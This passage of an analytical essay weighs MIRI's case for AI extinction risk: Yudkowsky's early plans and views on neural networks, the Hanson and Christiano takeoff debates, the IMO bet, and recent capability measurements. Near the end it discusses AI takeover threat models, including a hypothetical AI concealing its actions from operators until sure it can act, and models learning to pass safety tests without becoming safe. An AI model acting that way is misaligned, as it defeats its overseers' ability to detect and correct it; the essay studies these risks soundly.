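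The reply is weaker on Claim 4. MIRI can correctly say that practitioners are also guessing about superintelligence, since nobody has worked with one, but practitioners' guesses draw on experience with existing models. If capabilities grow in small steps, as Boaz Barak expects, people who have seen which methods carry over from one generation of models to the next have evidence about the following step that MIRI's researchers mostly lack. If there is a sharp break between systems that could not take over and the first one that could, that experience is worth much less. A reader who can't settle by argument whether there will be such a break therefore has some reason to give practitioners' intuitions more weight than MIRI's on how far lessons from one model apply to the next, but much less reason to do so on what happens once a system has a real option of taking over.

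## Did MIRI bet against deep learning, and does its critique depend on that bet?

MIRI's researchers lacked experience with neural networks partly because the institute had started out with a different idea of how people would build AI. Yudkowsky's writings over the years only partly fit the story critics often tell, in which MIRI bet on the wrong technology, lost, and kept issuing the same warning. The critic who reported his most damaging remark no longer stands by that memory.

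### Writing an AI by hand

In 2001 the institute was developing Flare, a programming language for writing a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own code. Ben Garfinkel quotes the Flare documentation in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. According to the documentation's foreword, "Earth Needs Flare", programmers would solve problems in Flare that they could not realistically solve in any other language. At the time Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to produce an AI that would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

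Yudkowsky then wrote "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a long paper on what a general intelligence consists of and how one might design it. By 2005 he had replaced that theory with one he considered much deeper. In a post for potential recruits, "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", he wrote that the new theory would save time and might mean the project needed fewer people, if they were brilliant.

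The institute never built this AI, and the forecast failed. Garfinkel also has the impression that the technical work has aged badly, but he admits he had not properly read "Levels of Organization", so his impression is weak evidence. Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, which includes Flare and the 2001 forecast but not the 2005 post. By Garfinkel's account, when Yudkowsky later wrote about those years, he mainly regretted overlooking the difficulty of alignment and did not examine why he had thought a handful of people could build AI so soon.

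### Neural networks before they worked

Yudkowsky planned to write an AI by hand, but he rejected symbolic AI, in which programmers give a machine explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", a post of 17 November 2008, he wrote that what people usually call good old-fashioned AI would never become generally intelligent, even on "a computer the size of the moon".

Yudkowsky was nearly as critical of neural networks, the connectionist alternative. He complained that people were still marketing them as a revolution after thirty years, though he added that their failure to produce real AI so far did not justify any particular conclusion. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* reproduces a summary of the post, which treats the two approaches as only two of many possible designs. Elsewhere in 2007 and 2008 he was more scornful, calling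 himself "no fan of neurons" and writing that a typical trained network resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

He did admire one robot that ran on a neural network of about twenty artificial neurons, each with its own name and equation. Its builders knew exactly how it worked. He also pointed out that some neural networks are mathematically equivalent to naive Bayes, a standard statistical method, and guessed that this was one reason networks often did well. So he thought neural networks could sometimes work, but he disliked the idea of building a mind without understanding it. One critic who went through the posts concluded that he thought building a mind that way could not succeed.

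His worry about safety was separate from these doubts. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), Yudkowsky objected that users had no idea how a neural network reached its decisions, and that this was hard to change. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which the world has "mature, powerful, publicly available AI techniques" that can produce dangerous AI but are useless for producing safe AI, so researchers would have to redo three decades of work from scratch. He wrote this about four years before deep learning began to take over the field.

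By 2016 MIRI was planning for the possibility that advanced AI would come from machine learning. Its second research agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, set out eight problems that would arise if learning systems became much more intelligent and autonomous. These included how to get a system to detect when its training examples leave the right answer unclear, and how to get it to pursue a goal without going to extremes. The agenda didn't become MIRI's main work.

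By 2023 Yudkowsky had plainly changed his mind about how far neural networks could go. In a TED talk that year he described current systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers. He guessed that AI smarter than humanity was "zero to two more breakthroughs" away, each as big as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman he treated his earlier doubts as a wrong prediction. When and why he changed his mind is much less clear. A critic who searched his writing and asked around found no public explanation, and the suggestion that the 2016 success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, convinced him is hearsay.

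### The remark on Facebook

That critic raised the matter under MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal. The critic also alleged that around 2015 or 2016, Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to artificial general intelligence. Deep learning had been advancing quickly for several years by then, so this would have been a much worse mistake than doubting neural networks in 2008.

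Another commenter replied that the part about symbolic AI was "made up, as far as I can tell", and quoted the sentence about the computer the size of the moon. The commenter asked for the original post and agreed that if Yudkowsky had said that about deep learning, it would count against his record. In January 2026 the critic added a correction after finding the old exchanges, which dated from about 2016 to 2018. The critic said some important details were wrong and asked readers to treat the story as "unreliable memory". This evidence is too weak to hold the remark against Yudkowsky.

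A MIRI employee made a broader denial in the same discussion. As he understood it, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AI. The employee said Yudkowsky offered his guesses about particular methods with "a sort of casual shrug", and that although some were wrong, none mattered to the larger argument. The 2008 posts support part of this, since Yudkowsky refuses in them to back either camp. But the account doesn't fit the early 2000s, when he expected a small team to build an AI from his own theory.

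### A bad forecast, a bad choice and a lack of skill

Critics draw three charges from this history, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

The charge of a **wrong forecast** is fair if it means that Yudkowsky did not see deep learning coming. On LessWrong, a critic collected his old statements and asked whether someone who expected the modern revolution could plausibly have written them. A defender did not claim that Yudkowsky had expected it, and counted the statements as evidence against his "research taste", meaning his sense of which directions will work, but not necessarily against his sense of which systems people can align. The defender also suggested that even if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of neural networks, he would probably have kept quiet about it publicly, for fear that people could not align them. Yudkowsky can't get credit for keeping quiet, because he mocked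 the enthusiasts.

Most experts made the same mistake. A long-standing LessWrong writer who followed neural networks at the time recalls that in 2008 even their keenest promoters could boast of little more than winning handwritten-digit recognition contests. He names Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as the only person who was right about both the promise of deep learning and its timing, and says Legg got other important things wrong. Missing deep learning is therefore no reason to rate Yudkowsky below the average AI researcher of 2008. But MIRI asks to be trusted more than the average researcher because of its foresight about AI, and it failed to foresee this large development.

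The second charge is that MIRI **chose the wrong research**. One critic argued that, whatever Yudkowsky wrote, MIRI bet against neural networks in practice by hiring people trained in abstract mathematics and philosophy. Yudkowsky has answered that MIRI never assumed all AI would run on logic. He explained that when a problem is very confusing, it helps to assume away all the obstacles but one, and that logic let his researchers isolate the problem of an AI that reasons about its own successors. This explains well why the work on Löb's theorem took the form it did. But such work was most likely to be useful if the builders of advanced AI understood their systems well enough to apply it, and with deep learning they don't. MIRI was therefore betting that builders would have this understanding, whether or not it expected them to. The critic thought MIRI's chance of success was very small, but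 agreed that this was a reasonable bet for at least one team to make.

The third charge is a **lack of relevant skill**. Missing the rise of deep learning doesn't show this, since nearly all the people who had the skill missed it too. The critic under the fundraising appeal instead claimed that some deep-learning experts think Yudkowsky is confused about basic points, and that he failed to defend a technical claim when they challenged him. The MIRI employee answered that you can find someone with credentials to say almost anything, and that readers who want to defer should look at the balance of expert opinion, which he called fairly split. Like Hinton's agreement, the balance of opinion is evidence about the danger, not about Yudkowsky's understanding of neural networks. Readers could judge his understanding better by examining his technical claims one by one than by counting his supporters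 or detractors.

### What changes if engineers train AI instead of writing it

If the early plan had worked, and today's most capable AI systems were programs that people had written and could read, some but not all of MIRI's critique would be different.

**Claim 2** would change most. It concerns training methods that give AI systems goals nobody chose or can check, so in its present form it doesn't apply to a program whose programmers wrote its goal into the code. They would still have had a serious problem, because nobody knew how to express what people value in a programming language, though they could at least have read the code to see what they had told the program to do. The MIRI employee therefore argues that deep learning makes matters worse. He says Yudkowsky had argued that alignment would be hard even with a machine made of well-understood parts, and the world then got machines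 that nobody understands.

Unlike hand-written AI, deep learning models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which Clara Collier argues in her review for Asterisk conveys human values and ways of thinking. She finds the misbehaviour of current models easy to understand in human terms. Chatbots flatter their users, for instance, because flattery keeps people engaged and makes money. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, as an example of an AI becoming alien. Collier answers that Sydney acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is hardly alien, and that such open hostility has become extremely rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users when she wrote. She agrees that methods that worked on a small model from 2023 may not work on much more capable ones, but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should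 have told readers that these methods exist.

The MIRI employee says that the book and its online supplement answer the point about human text. One difficulty with that point is that training on text rewards a model for predicting what people write, which it can do without sharing their aims, as a good detective predicts a criminal. Developers also train models by trial and error on tasks such as programming, and goals that arise at that stage may owe little to the text. Even so, a system trained on almost everything people have written is a more promising starting point than a program into which someone must write all of human morality by hand. Researchers should look at how actual models behave for evidence of whether a model that understands human values also holds them. MIRI is right that its case is stronger because deep learning makes a system's goals harder to check, but it should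 also acknowledge that deep learning may make those goals less strange, which would weaken its case.

**Claim 3**, about extinction, hardly depends on how engineers build AI. A system has the same reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off whether its goal is written in a line of code or encoded in billions of numbers. The employee compares forecasting the outcome to watching Stockfish play chess, where an observer can't predict its moves but can be confident that it will win.

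The comparison assumes, however, that the system consistently pursues a goal. The designers of a hand-written AI could have ensured this by building the goal in, but with a trained network it has to be shown. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that an AI might care about nothing and serve as a tool for people to direct, or that it might win and still make a deal with humanity. He thought MIRI could rule out such cases only with a detailed account of how real systems work. As MIRI argues, the demand for AI that can finish long projects makes persistent pursuit of goals plausible, but it is less certain than it would have been for a machine deliberately built to maximise something. Claim 3 therefore still holds for trained networks, with slightly more room for doubt.

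The effect on **Claim 4**, about methods that worked on weaker systems, is mixed. In the older scenario, an AI rewrote its own code, so the dangerous version might have had little in common with the one its programmers had tested. Today's developers make each model by roughly the same recipe as the last, with more data and computing power, and Collier points out that progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws. Developers therefore have better grounds for expecting that what worked on one model will work on the next. But scaling laws predict how well a model will perform, not what goals it will have. The designers of a hand-written system might have had a theory of why it behaved well, and could have worked out whether those reasons would still hold in a stronger version, whereas people who train networks have to extrapolate from past models.

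The part of Claim 4 about having no second try doesn't depend on the technology. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, MIRI researcher Max Harms compares the situation to deflecting a killer asteroid. Earlier experience with spacecraft would be relevant, but people would still get only one attempt, because the consequences of a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible.

### Why the conclusion stayed the same

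Collier's main complaint is about how Yudkowsky and Soares think, more than any single claim. She notes that they now write at length about deep learning, yet "come to the exact same conclusions they always have", although the architecture, the training methods and the requirements for progress all differ from what Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. She calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". As she sees it, they cite facts about current AI when these help their case and fall back on pure reasoning when they don't.

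Collier's best example is the chapter on how developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. The chapter presents this as a reason to expect strange goals. But Yudkowsky already expected strange goals in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI. His reason then was a sudden and extreme shift in an AI's values as it improved itself into a superintelligence. Collier says that Soares still believed in this shift in 2022. She argues that if the shift happens whatever the starting point, it makes no difference whether developers grew or crafted the system.

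An innocent explanation for this is that someone can have two separate reasons for the same conclusion. A reader who doubts that values shift during self-improvement may still be persuaded by the fact that nobody can inspect a network's goals. Harms defends the book similarly. Most of his reply concerns the speed of AI progress, but he says that whether or not the rest of the argument holds, the point that AI minds are alien and opaque "still stands". The employee who replied under the fundraising appeal goes further. He says that people often mistake MIRI's arguments about how hard the problem would be under favourable conditions for predictions about which conditions will hold. For example, MIRI once argued that a sufficiently capable AI would escape even from careful developers who kept it off the internet. The leading companies now routinely connect their systems to the internet, and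 he finds it odd that anyone takes this as a refutation.

A generous reading of MIRI's consistency is that its argument was about any sufficiently powerful machine with goals, and that deep learning left the argument unchanged or made it stronger. A suspicious reading is that Yudkowsky reached his conclusion early and has found new reasons for it whenever the old ones went out of date.

The 2008 essay on global risk is good evidence for the generous reading. Before neural networks had succeeded, Yudkowsky argued that they would be especially dangerous because they were opaque, which is still the reason given in Claim 2. The essay also shows that he thought the choice of technology mattered, since he hoped that people could make a well-understood design safe. The employee's claim that this choice was never crucial is therefore too strong. It mattered more to whether anyone could reduce the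 danger from AI than to whether the danger existed.

Collier also overstates how little has changed. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s, while MIRI's research leadership now says "upward of 90%" without aggressive government action. The two figures may not refer to quite the same event, and the earlier one is from memory. MIRI's proposed remedy has changed even more. In 2005 the plan was for a few brilliant programmers to build a safe AI first. The book proposes forbidding anyone to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips are worth over $200,000, according to Harms. That policy only makes sense if dangerous AI needs a lot of specialised hardware, which is true of deep learning but was not true of the AI Yudkowsky once hoped to write. The very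 low limit may still partly reflect the older view, since on Collier's reading the authors believe that an AI able to improve its own code would make hardware largely irrelevant.

It might seem suspicious that Yudkowsky's estimate went up after his forecast failed, but this can be perfectly reasonable. Write E for extinction and N for the event that opaque neural networks are what leads to superintelligence. The rules of probability require

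P(E) = P(E | N) · P(N) + P(E | not N) · P(not N)

To take invented numbers, suppose that in 2010 someone gave N a 10 per cent chance, and thought extinction 95 per cent likely if N happened and 45 per cent likely if it didn't. Her overall estimate would be 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45, or 50 per cent. If she then became certain of N, she should raise her estimate to 95 per cent. A large rise after an unexpected event can therefore be consistent with what a person believed before it.

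The same rules require that some possible news would lower her estimate. If every development in AI makes a person more afraid, either the news has been uniformly bad or the person isn't responding to it. The generous reading would therefore be much stronger if MIRI could point to developments that lowered its estimate, even slightly, before other considerations raised it again. Training on human text is an obvious candidate, because it eases a problem that hand-written AI would have faced. Collier finds nothing in the book suggesting that its authors gave this any weight.

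Future evidence could separate the two readings more clearly. If researchers learned to read a network's goals reliably from its internals, that would remove the problem Claim 2 describes, and someone whose fear rested on opacity should become less afraid. Harms thinks it is hard to say whether the first dangerous superintelligence will be very similar to current models, and writes that this uncertainty makes him more worried, so he should become less worried as the evidence for similarity grows. MIRI could make both tests much more informative by stating beforehand how far its estimate of the risk would fall.

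## Has AI advanced as abruptly as MIRI expected, and does its critique need that?

How closely the first dangerous superintelligence will resemble today's models depends partly on how quickly AI gets from one to the other. Yudkowsky used to expect this to take weeks or less, and critics say the steady progress of recent years has proved him wrong. Several of his old predictions have failed, but his main one was about what happens once AI can improve itself without much human help, and nobody has seen that yet.

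### How an intelligence explosion would work

AI research takes intelligence, so a capable enough AI system could do it. If such a system made itself slightly more capable, the new version might find improvements the old one would have missed, and those might lead to others. Yudkowsky calls the result "FOOM", and the more formal name is an intelligence explosion.

Whether there is an explosion depends on how much each round of improvement yields compared with the round before. Call this ratio k, and let the first gain be one unit. The total gain is then

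1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k). When k is 0.5, all the later rounds together add only as much as the first, and progress stops unless people keep working on it. If k is 1 or more, the gains continue until something outside the loop limits them, such as a shortage of chips. In a 2021 discussion that MIRI published, Yudkowsky compared this to two almost identical nuclear reactors. If each round of splitting atoms causes 0.999 times as many splits in the next round, the reaction dies down, but at 1.001 times it grows out of control.

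The ratio doesn't determine how long an explosion would take. People would have time to react if each round took a year, but not if it took an hour. Much of the argument about takeoff is about how long the rounds would take and how gradually k approaches 1.

Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* gives Yudkowsky's explanation, which comes from a discussion of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart set out to build tools that would improve the human intellect, which his team could then use to build better tools. The team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky argued that such tools do only a small part of the work. If a tool accounts for 5 per cent of a team's performance, making it 50 per cent better improves the team by 2.5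 per cent, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the gain is 25 per cent. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste text, but he couldn't rewrite the parts of the brain that think of good sentences, whereas an AI might be able to rewrite the equivalent parts of itself.

Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion could start in several ways. Researchers who were good at finding tricks but understood little about minds might build an AI that was less intelligent than they were but much faster, and it might then improve itself. Or they might build one that did many tasks well but couldn't improve itself. They could then improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps to average human ability, particularly if it already used a lot of hardware. Yudkowsky considered this less likely but saw nothing that ruled it out. According to Sotala, Yudkowsky left no room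 for programmers gradually taking an AI from a roughly human level to a mildly superhuman one without setting off an explosion.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a short guide to the exchange, they debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.

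Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull far ahead of everything else in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He imagined a small team of programmers in a basement combining a few deep insights with published research to write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He described this as "a brain in a box in a basement", which has become the best-known line of the debate. The *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* shows that he used the phrase at that event and had borrowed it from someone else.

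Yudkowsky thought the team in the basement would not need much computing power. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes his rough estimate that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that a 1996 desktop might be enough.

The most extreme number from the debate is less clearly Yudkowsky's. Garfinkel writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky thought economic output could at least plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 100 billion billion, in not much more than a week. But a footnote shows that Hanson supplied the number. Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right, unless you're talking about the tail end", after the AI has developed nanotechnology. He suggested that the AI would take some number of years to reach a critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude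 before developing nanotechnology, and more afterwards. This is still an extraordinary forecast, but it begins with years of ordinary development.

Hanson also expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, but he thought many firms and many machines would improve together. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones. He knew of no small team that had suddenly become powerful through tools that improved each other, and he asked why an AI should be different. He expected future AI's abilities to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", meaning how much it knew and how much hardware it ran on. He preferred to forecast with ideas that economists had already tested on many cases of growth.

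Yudkowsky answered that economists had only studied economies in which human brains did the research. If researchers ran on computer chips, and so thought faster with each new generation of chips, he saw no reason for progress to continue at its old pace.

### Who came closer

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the predictions that later events have tested and judges each by whose followers would have been more surprised. Yudkowsky wins on Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson considered a promising route to AI and Yudkowsky considered mostly bogus. He also gets some credit for expecting AI before detailed computer copies of human brains, which Hanson thought slightly more likely to come first.

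Hanson was right that AI projects would benefit from each other's work. In 2008, Yudkowsky concluded from the great variety of AI designs that an improvement to one system would rarely help another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out varied and then converge, as cars did. Most developers now use the same network design, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text.

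Hanson was also much closer on computing power. The review dates the rise of deep learning to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its developers could make it so large only because they ran it on graphics chips. Over the next eight years, the computing power that developers used for training doubled about every six months, which would have greatly surprised anyone who believed Yudkowsky. The review concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall, though someone who weighed the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

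Yudkowsky reads the same history differently. In 2021 he said events had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own position was, and he counted this as his mistake. He was thinking of systems such as AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that shocked specialists in predicting the shapes of proteins. In his view, Hanson expected AI to improve smoothly and one subject at a time, but fairly simple methods gave AI broad abilities sooner than even Yudkowsky had argued.

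In their debate, Hanson was closer to right about what AI would need and how its builders would work, and Yudkowsky was closer to right about how much a general method could do. The central prediction, that an AI able to do AI research on its own would quickly overtake everyone else, remains untested.

Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power counts heavily against the idea that a small team could build powerful AI in a basement, but only moderately against the prediction about speed. If powerful AI needs an enormous data centre, such a team can't build it, and an AI that needs more hardware has to buy, steal or make it. But an AI that already runs in an enormous data centre could apply a better algorithm to all of that hardware at once. Yudkowsky considered this case in the debate and didn't expect it, but he wouldn't call it implausible.

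### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano made a more detailed case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", and he and Yudkowsky argued about it online on 14 and 15 September 2021, according to MIRI's index of the conversations. Christiano calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with his starting point of 3 per cent, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards.

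He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. Companies would be competing to make AI useful and investing heavily, so they would exploit any new ability as soon as they could.

Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain machinery of humans, yet they have nothing like a tenth of the impact. He also argued that no company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached a tenth of Amazon's value. Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees in his essay, arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows what is possible.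 Few genes changed as humans evolved from an ape, yet humans can do vastly more, so he concluded that a small change in design must sometimes bring a huge gain in ability.

Yudkowsky also thought that laws, bureaucracy and slow adoption would prevent early AI from having much effect on the economy. A company that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day gains little if approval takes months. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead".

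Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually until AI had doubled the speed of AI research as a whole. After that, he said, the next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. If this pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). So Christiano's slow takeoff can end in an explosion too. He and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about the years before it, when Christiano thinks AI will already be a gigantic industry and people will have had plenty of warning.

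World output is an awkward measure of how abruptly AI advances. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes how AI could improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test, because it might remain a small part of the economy until it was about to take over the rest. Open Philanthropy has proposed measuring the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This measure leaves out delays in adoption, but judging what AI could automate is harder than looking up economic growth.

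### The Olympiad bet

Individual results in AI didn't settle the matter either. In a later round of the conversations, which MIRI also published, Yudkowsky called one result in October 2021 "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later he thought EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games, would refute Christiano's view if the reports were true.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would be settled before any takeoff, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Under the terms Christiano (2022) set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal, within the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent, which Christiano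 later treated as exactly 16. Christiano also put a 4 per cent chance on an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility, measured in bits, on whether an AI would win gold. If one did, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. After a gold medal, a reader who had trusted the two equally and judged them on this bet alone would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano at first suggested that readers adjust their trust this way. He withdrew that as general advice after a commenter objected that the adjustment was far too strong, since neither man had thought carefully about the subject.

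In 2025 he gave more detailed conditions in a comment on a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to finish the AI before 15 July 2025. It had to solve enough of that year's problems fully correctly to earn a gold medal, taking no more than 4.5 hours on each day's problems. It could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language. The developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full-length attempts and report the best. Yudkowsky had spoken more loosely of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano conceded that they might not have been predicting quite the same event.

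In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog that it scored 35 points out of 42. A commenter on Christiano's post thought that this did not yet satisfy the terms, but another later reported that the market had resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

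Christiano had said beforehand that if he lost, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from perhaps 30 per cent to 50. This implies that he considered a gold medal about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming than if it wasn't. He would also become more confident that powerful AI was coming soon. But he warned that the bet mainly tested one of his hunches about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in getting machines to prove theorems, so a jump there wouldn't show that AI also jumps in areas where large companies compete.

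The way AI reached the gold standard also makes the result weaker evidence of abrupt progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that AI systems could already solve contest problems of easy to medium difficulty, and that the medal mostly reflected greater reliability. AI did not solve the one very hard problem of 2025, which was among the three hardest since 2000. If that is right, Yudkowsky beat Christiano, who believed in gradual progress, because gradual progress had gone further than either expected. Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely, and one commenter in 2022 thought most people in deep learning would have put the chance above 16 per cent. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the better forecast, but the bet does little to support a fast takeoff.

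### How fast AI is improving now

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. According to its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen roughly 15 points a year, with no clear sign of further acceleration.

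METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In May 2026 METR reported that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the best model's was by then at least that long. METR's tasks may therefore not show any further acceleration since then.

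Anthropic's September 2026 figures come closer to testing the idea of an intelligence explosion, because they concern AI that does AI research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

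A doubling of the pace would have been surprising at this stage, however good Claude is. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The lack of a doubling so far is therefore only slight evidence against an explosion later.

Most of these measurements fit both views. Progress so far looks like the long period Christiano predicted, in which AI gradually becomes more useful to AI researchers. It also looks like the smooth path to human ability that Yudkowsky considered less likely in 2008 but did not rule out. Ordinary economic growth doesn't favor either view, since Yudkowsky expects it to last until the end and the four-year doubling of output that Christiano predicted could still come.

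The evidence does count against the idea that an obscure team would surprise the world with a small program. Collier points out in Asterisk that Yudkowsky also once predicted that AI would take almost no time to go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein, and that it has spent plenty of time in between. An intelligence explosion beyond that range is still possible. The evidence against Yudkowsky's theory would be much stronger if AI systems became better at AI research than the best human researchers and progress still continued at a steady rate for years.

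### Does claim 4 need a fast takeoff?

Collier argues that claim 4, about untested methods and the lack of a second try, depends on a fast takeoff, which the book hardly defends. Like Barak, she thinks that if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, developers can learn from each system before they build the next. The book's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot" would then be true only if the dangerous system differed so much from its predecessors that studying them was useless. Collier also notes that even *AI 2027*, a fairly extreme scenario, has several competing AIs that become more capable and more power-seeking over years, which gives people many chances to catch them.

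*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* supports her on one point. In a fast takeoff, the risk never looks much more obvious than it does now, whereas in a slow one, many alignment problems appear first in systems that can't cause a catastrophe, and ordinary companies have their own reasons to fix them.

In response to an earlier version of Collier's review, Yudkowsky said that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. He had said much the same to Christiano in 2021. He wrote that "EVERYONE STILL DIES" even if someone first uses fairly crude AI to persuade voters to open borders and allow more housing, and the world economy doubles over four years as a result before anyone builds a more dangerous system.

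Part of his case is that an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its abilities grow smoothly. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would expect them to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious. A slightly more capable AI, sure that it could hide everything, would act. Its operators would have seen a long series of well-behaved systems and then a disaster. He thought an earlier, weaker AI might avoid some actions because it knew people would disapprove, and that its operators would probably be pleased.

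He also doubted that people would make good use of warnings. Christiano expected the world to be "freaking out" by the time very powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when rich countries got most of the vaccines they needed and then didn't hurry to build more factories. He expected that even if one company took a warning seriously and stopped, it would be unable to fix the problem and another company would go ahead.

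Collier and Yudkowsky are partly defending claims of different strength. A slow takeoff doesn't make claim 4 false, because some system must still be the first that could win, as the book's defenders replied to Barak. But MIRI also says that developers will almost certainly fail, and a slow takeoff makes this much harder to believe, because it gives people time to find out why their methods work. Collier is right that a reader who expects slow progress should not accept a probability above 90 per cent based on claim 4.

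The claim that a failure allows no second try also depends somewhat on takeoff speed. If several AI systems have similar power and only one turns on people, the others might help stop it. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that this assumes the others are safely aligned, even though their developers face the same unsolved problem. If the developers use similar methods, their systems might well fail in the same way at about the same time. The objection is good, but it replaces the claim that one system will be far ahead with a claim about how often alignment methods fail together, which MIRI would have to argue for separately.

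### What more time would teach developers

Suppose a record-setting AI model is released every seven weeks. Suppose AI also passes through a dangerous period, which begins with the first models that show serious signs of wanting power and ends with the first that could take it. If the period lasts a week, developers will probably see no new record-setting model during it. If it lasts a year, they will see about 7, and if it lasts five years, about 37.

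Good behaviour from 37 models would be some evidence that developers' methods work, but not enough to be reassuring if a single failure could kill everyone. If each model were a fair and independent test of those methods, and all 37 behaved well, this would rule out a failure rate above about 8 per cent per model at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Seven well-behaved models would rule out only rates above about 35 per cent.

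The models would not be independent tests either, since developers build them all with much the same recipe. If the recipe has a flaw that shows only when a model could really take over, all 37 models would have it and nobody would see it. Developers also train models not to do whatever their tests have caught, so a later model may pass because it has become safe or because it has learned what the tests detect. Yudkowsky's point about concealment makes this worse, because the models closest to the dangerous one would be the best at hiding. And if AI does more of the research, new models may arrive faster than people can study them.

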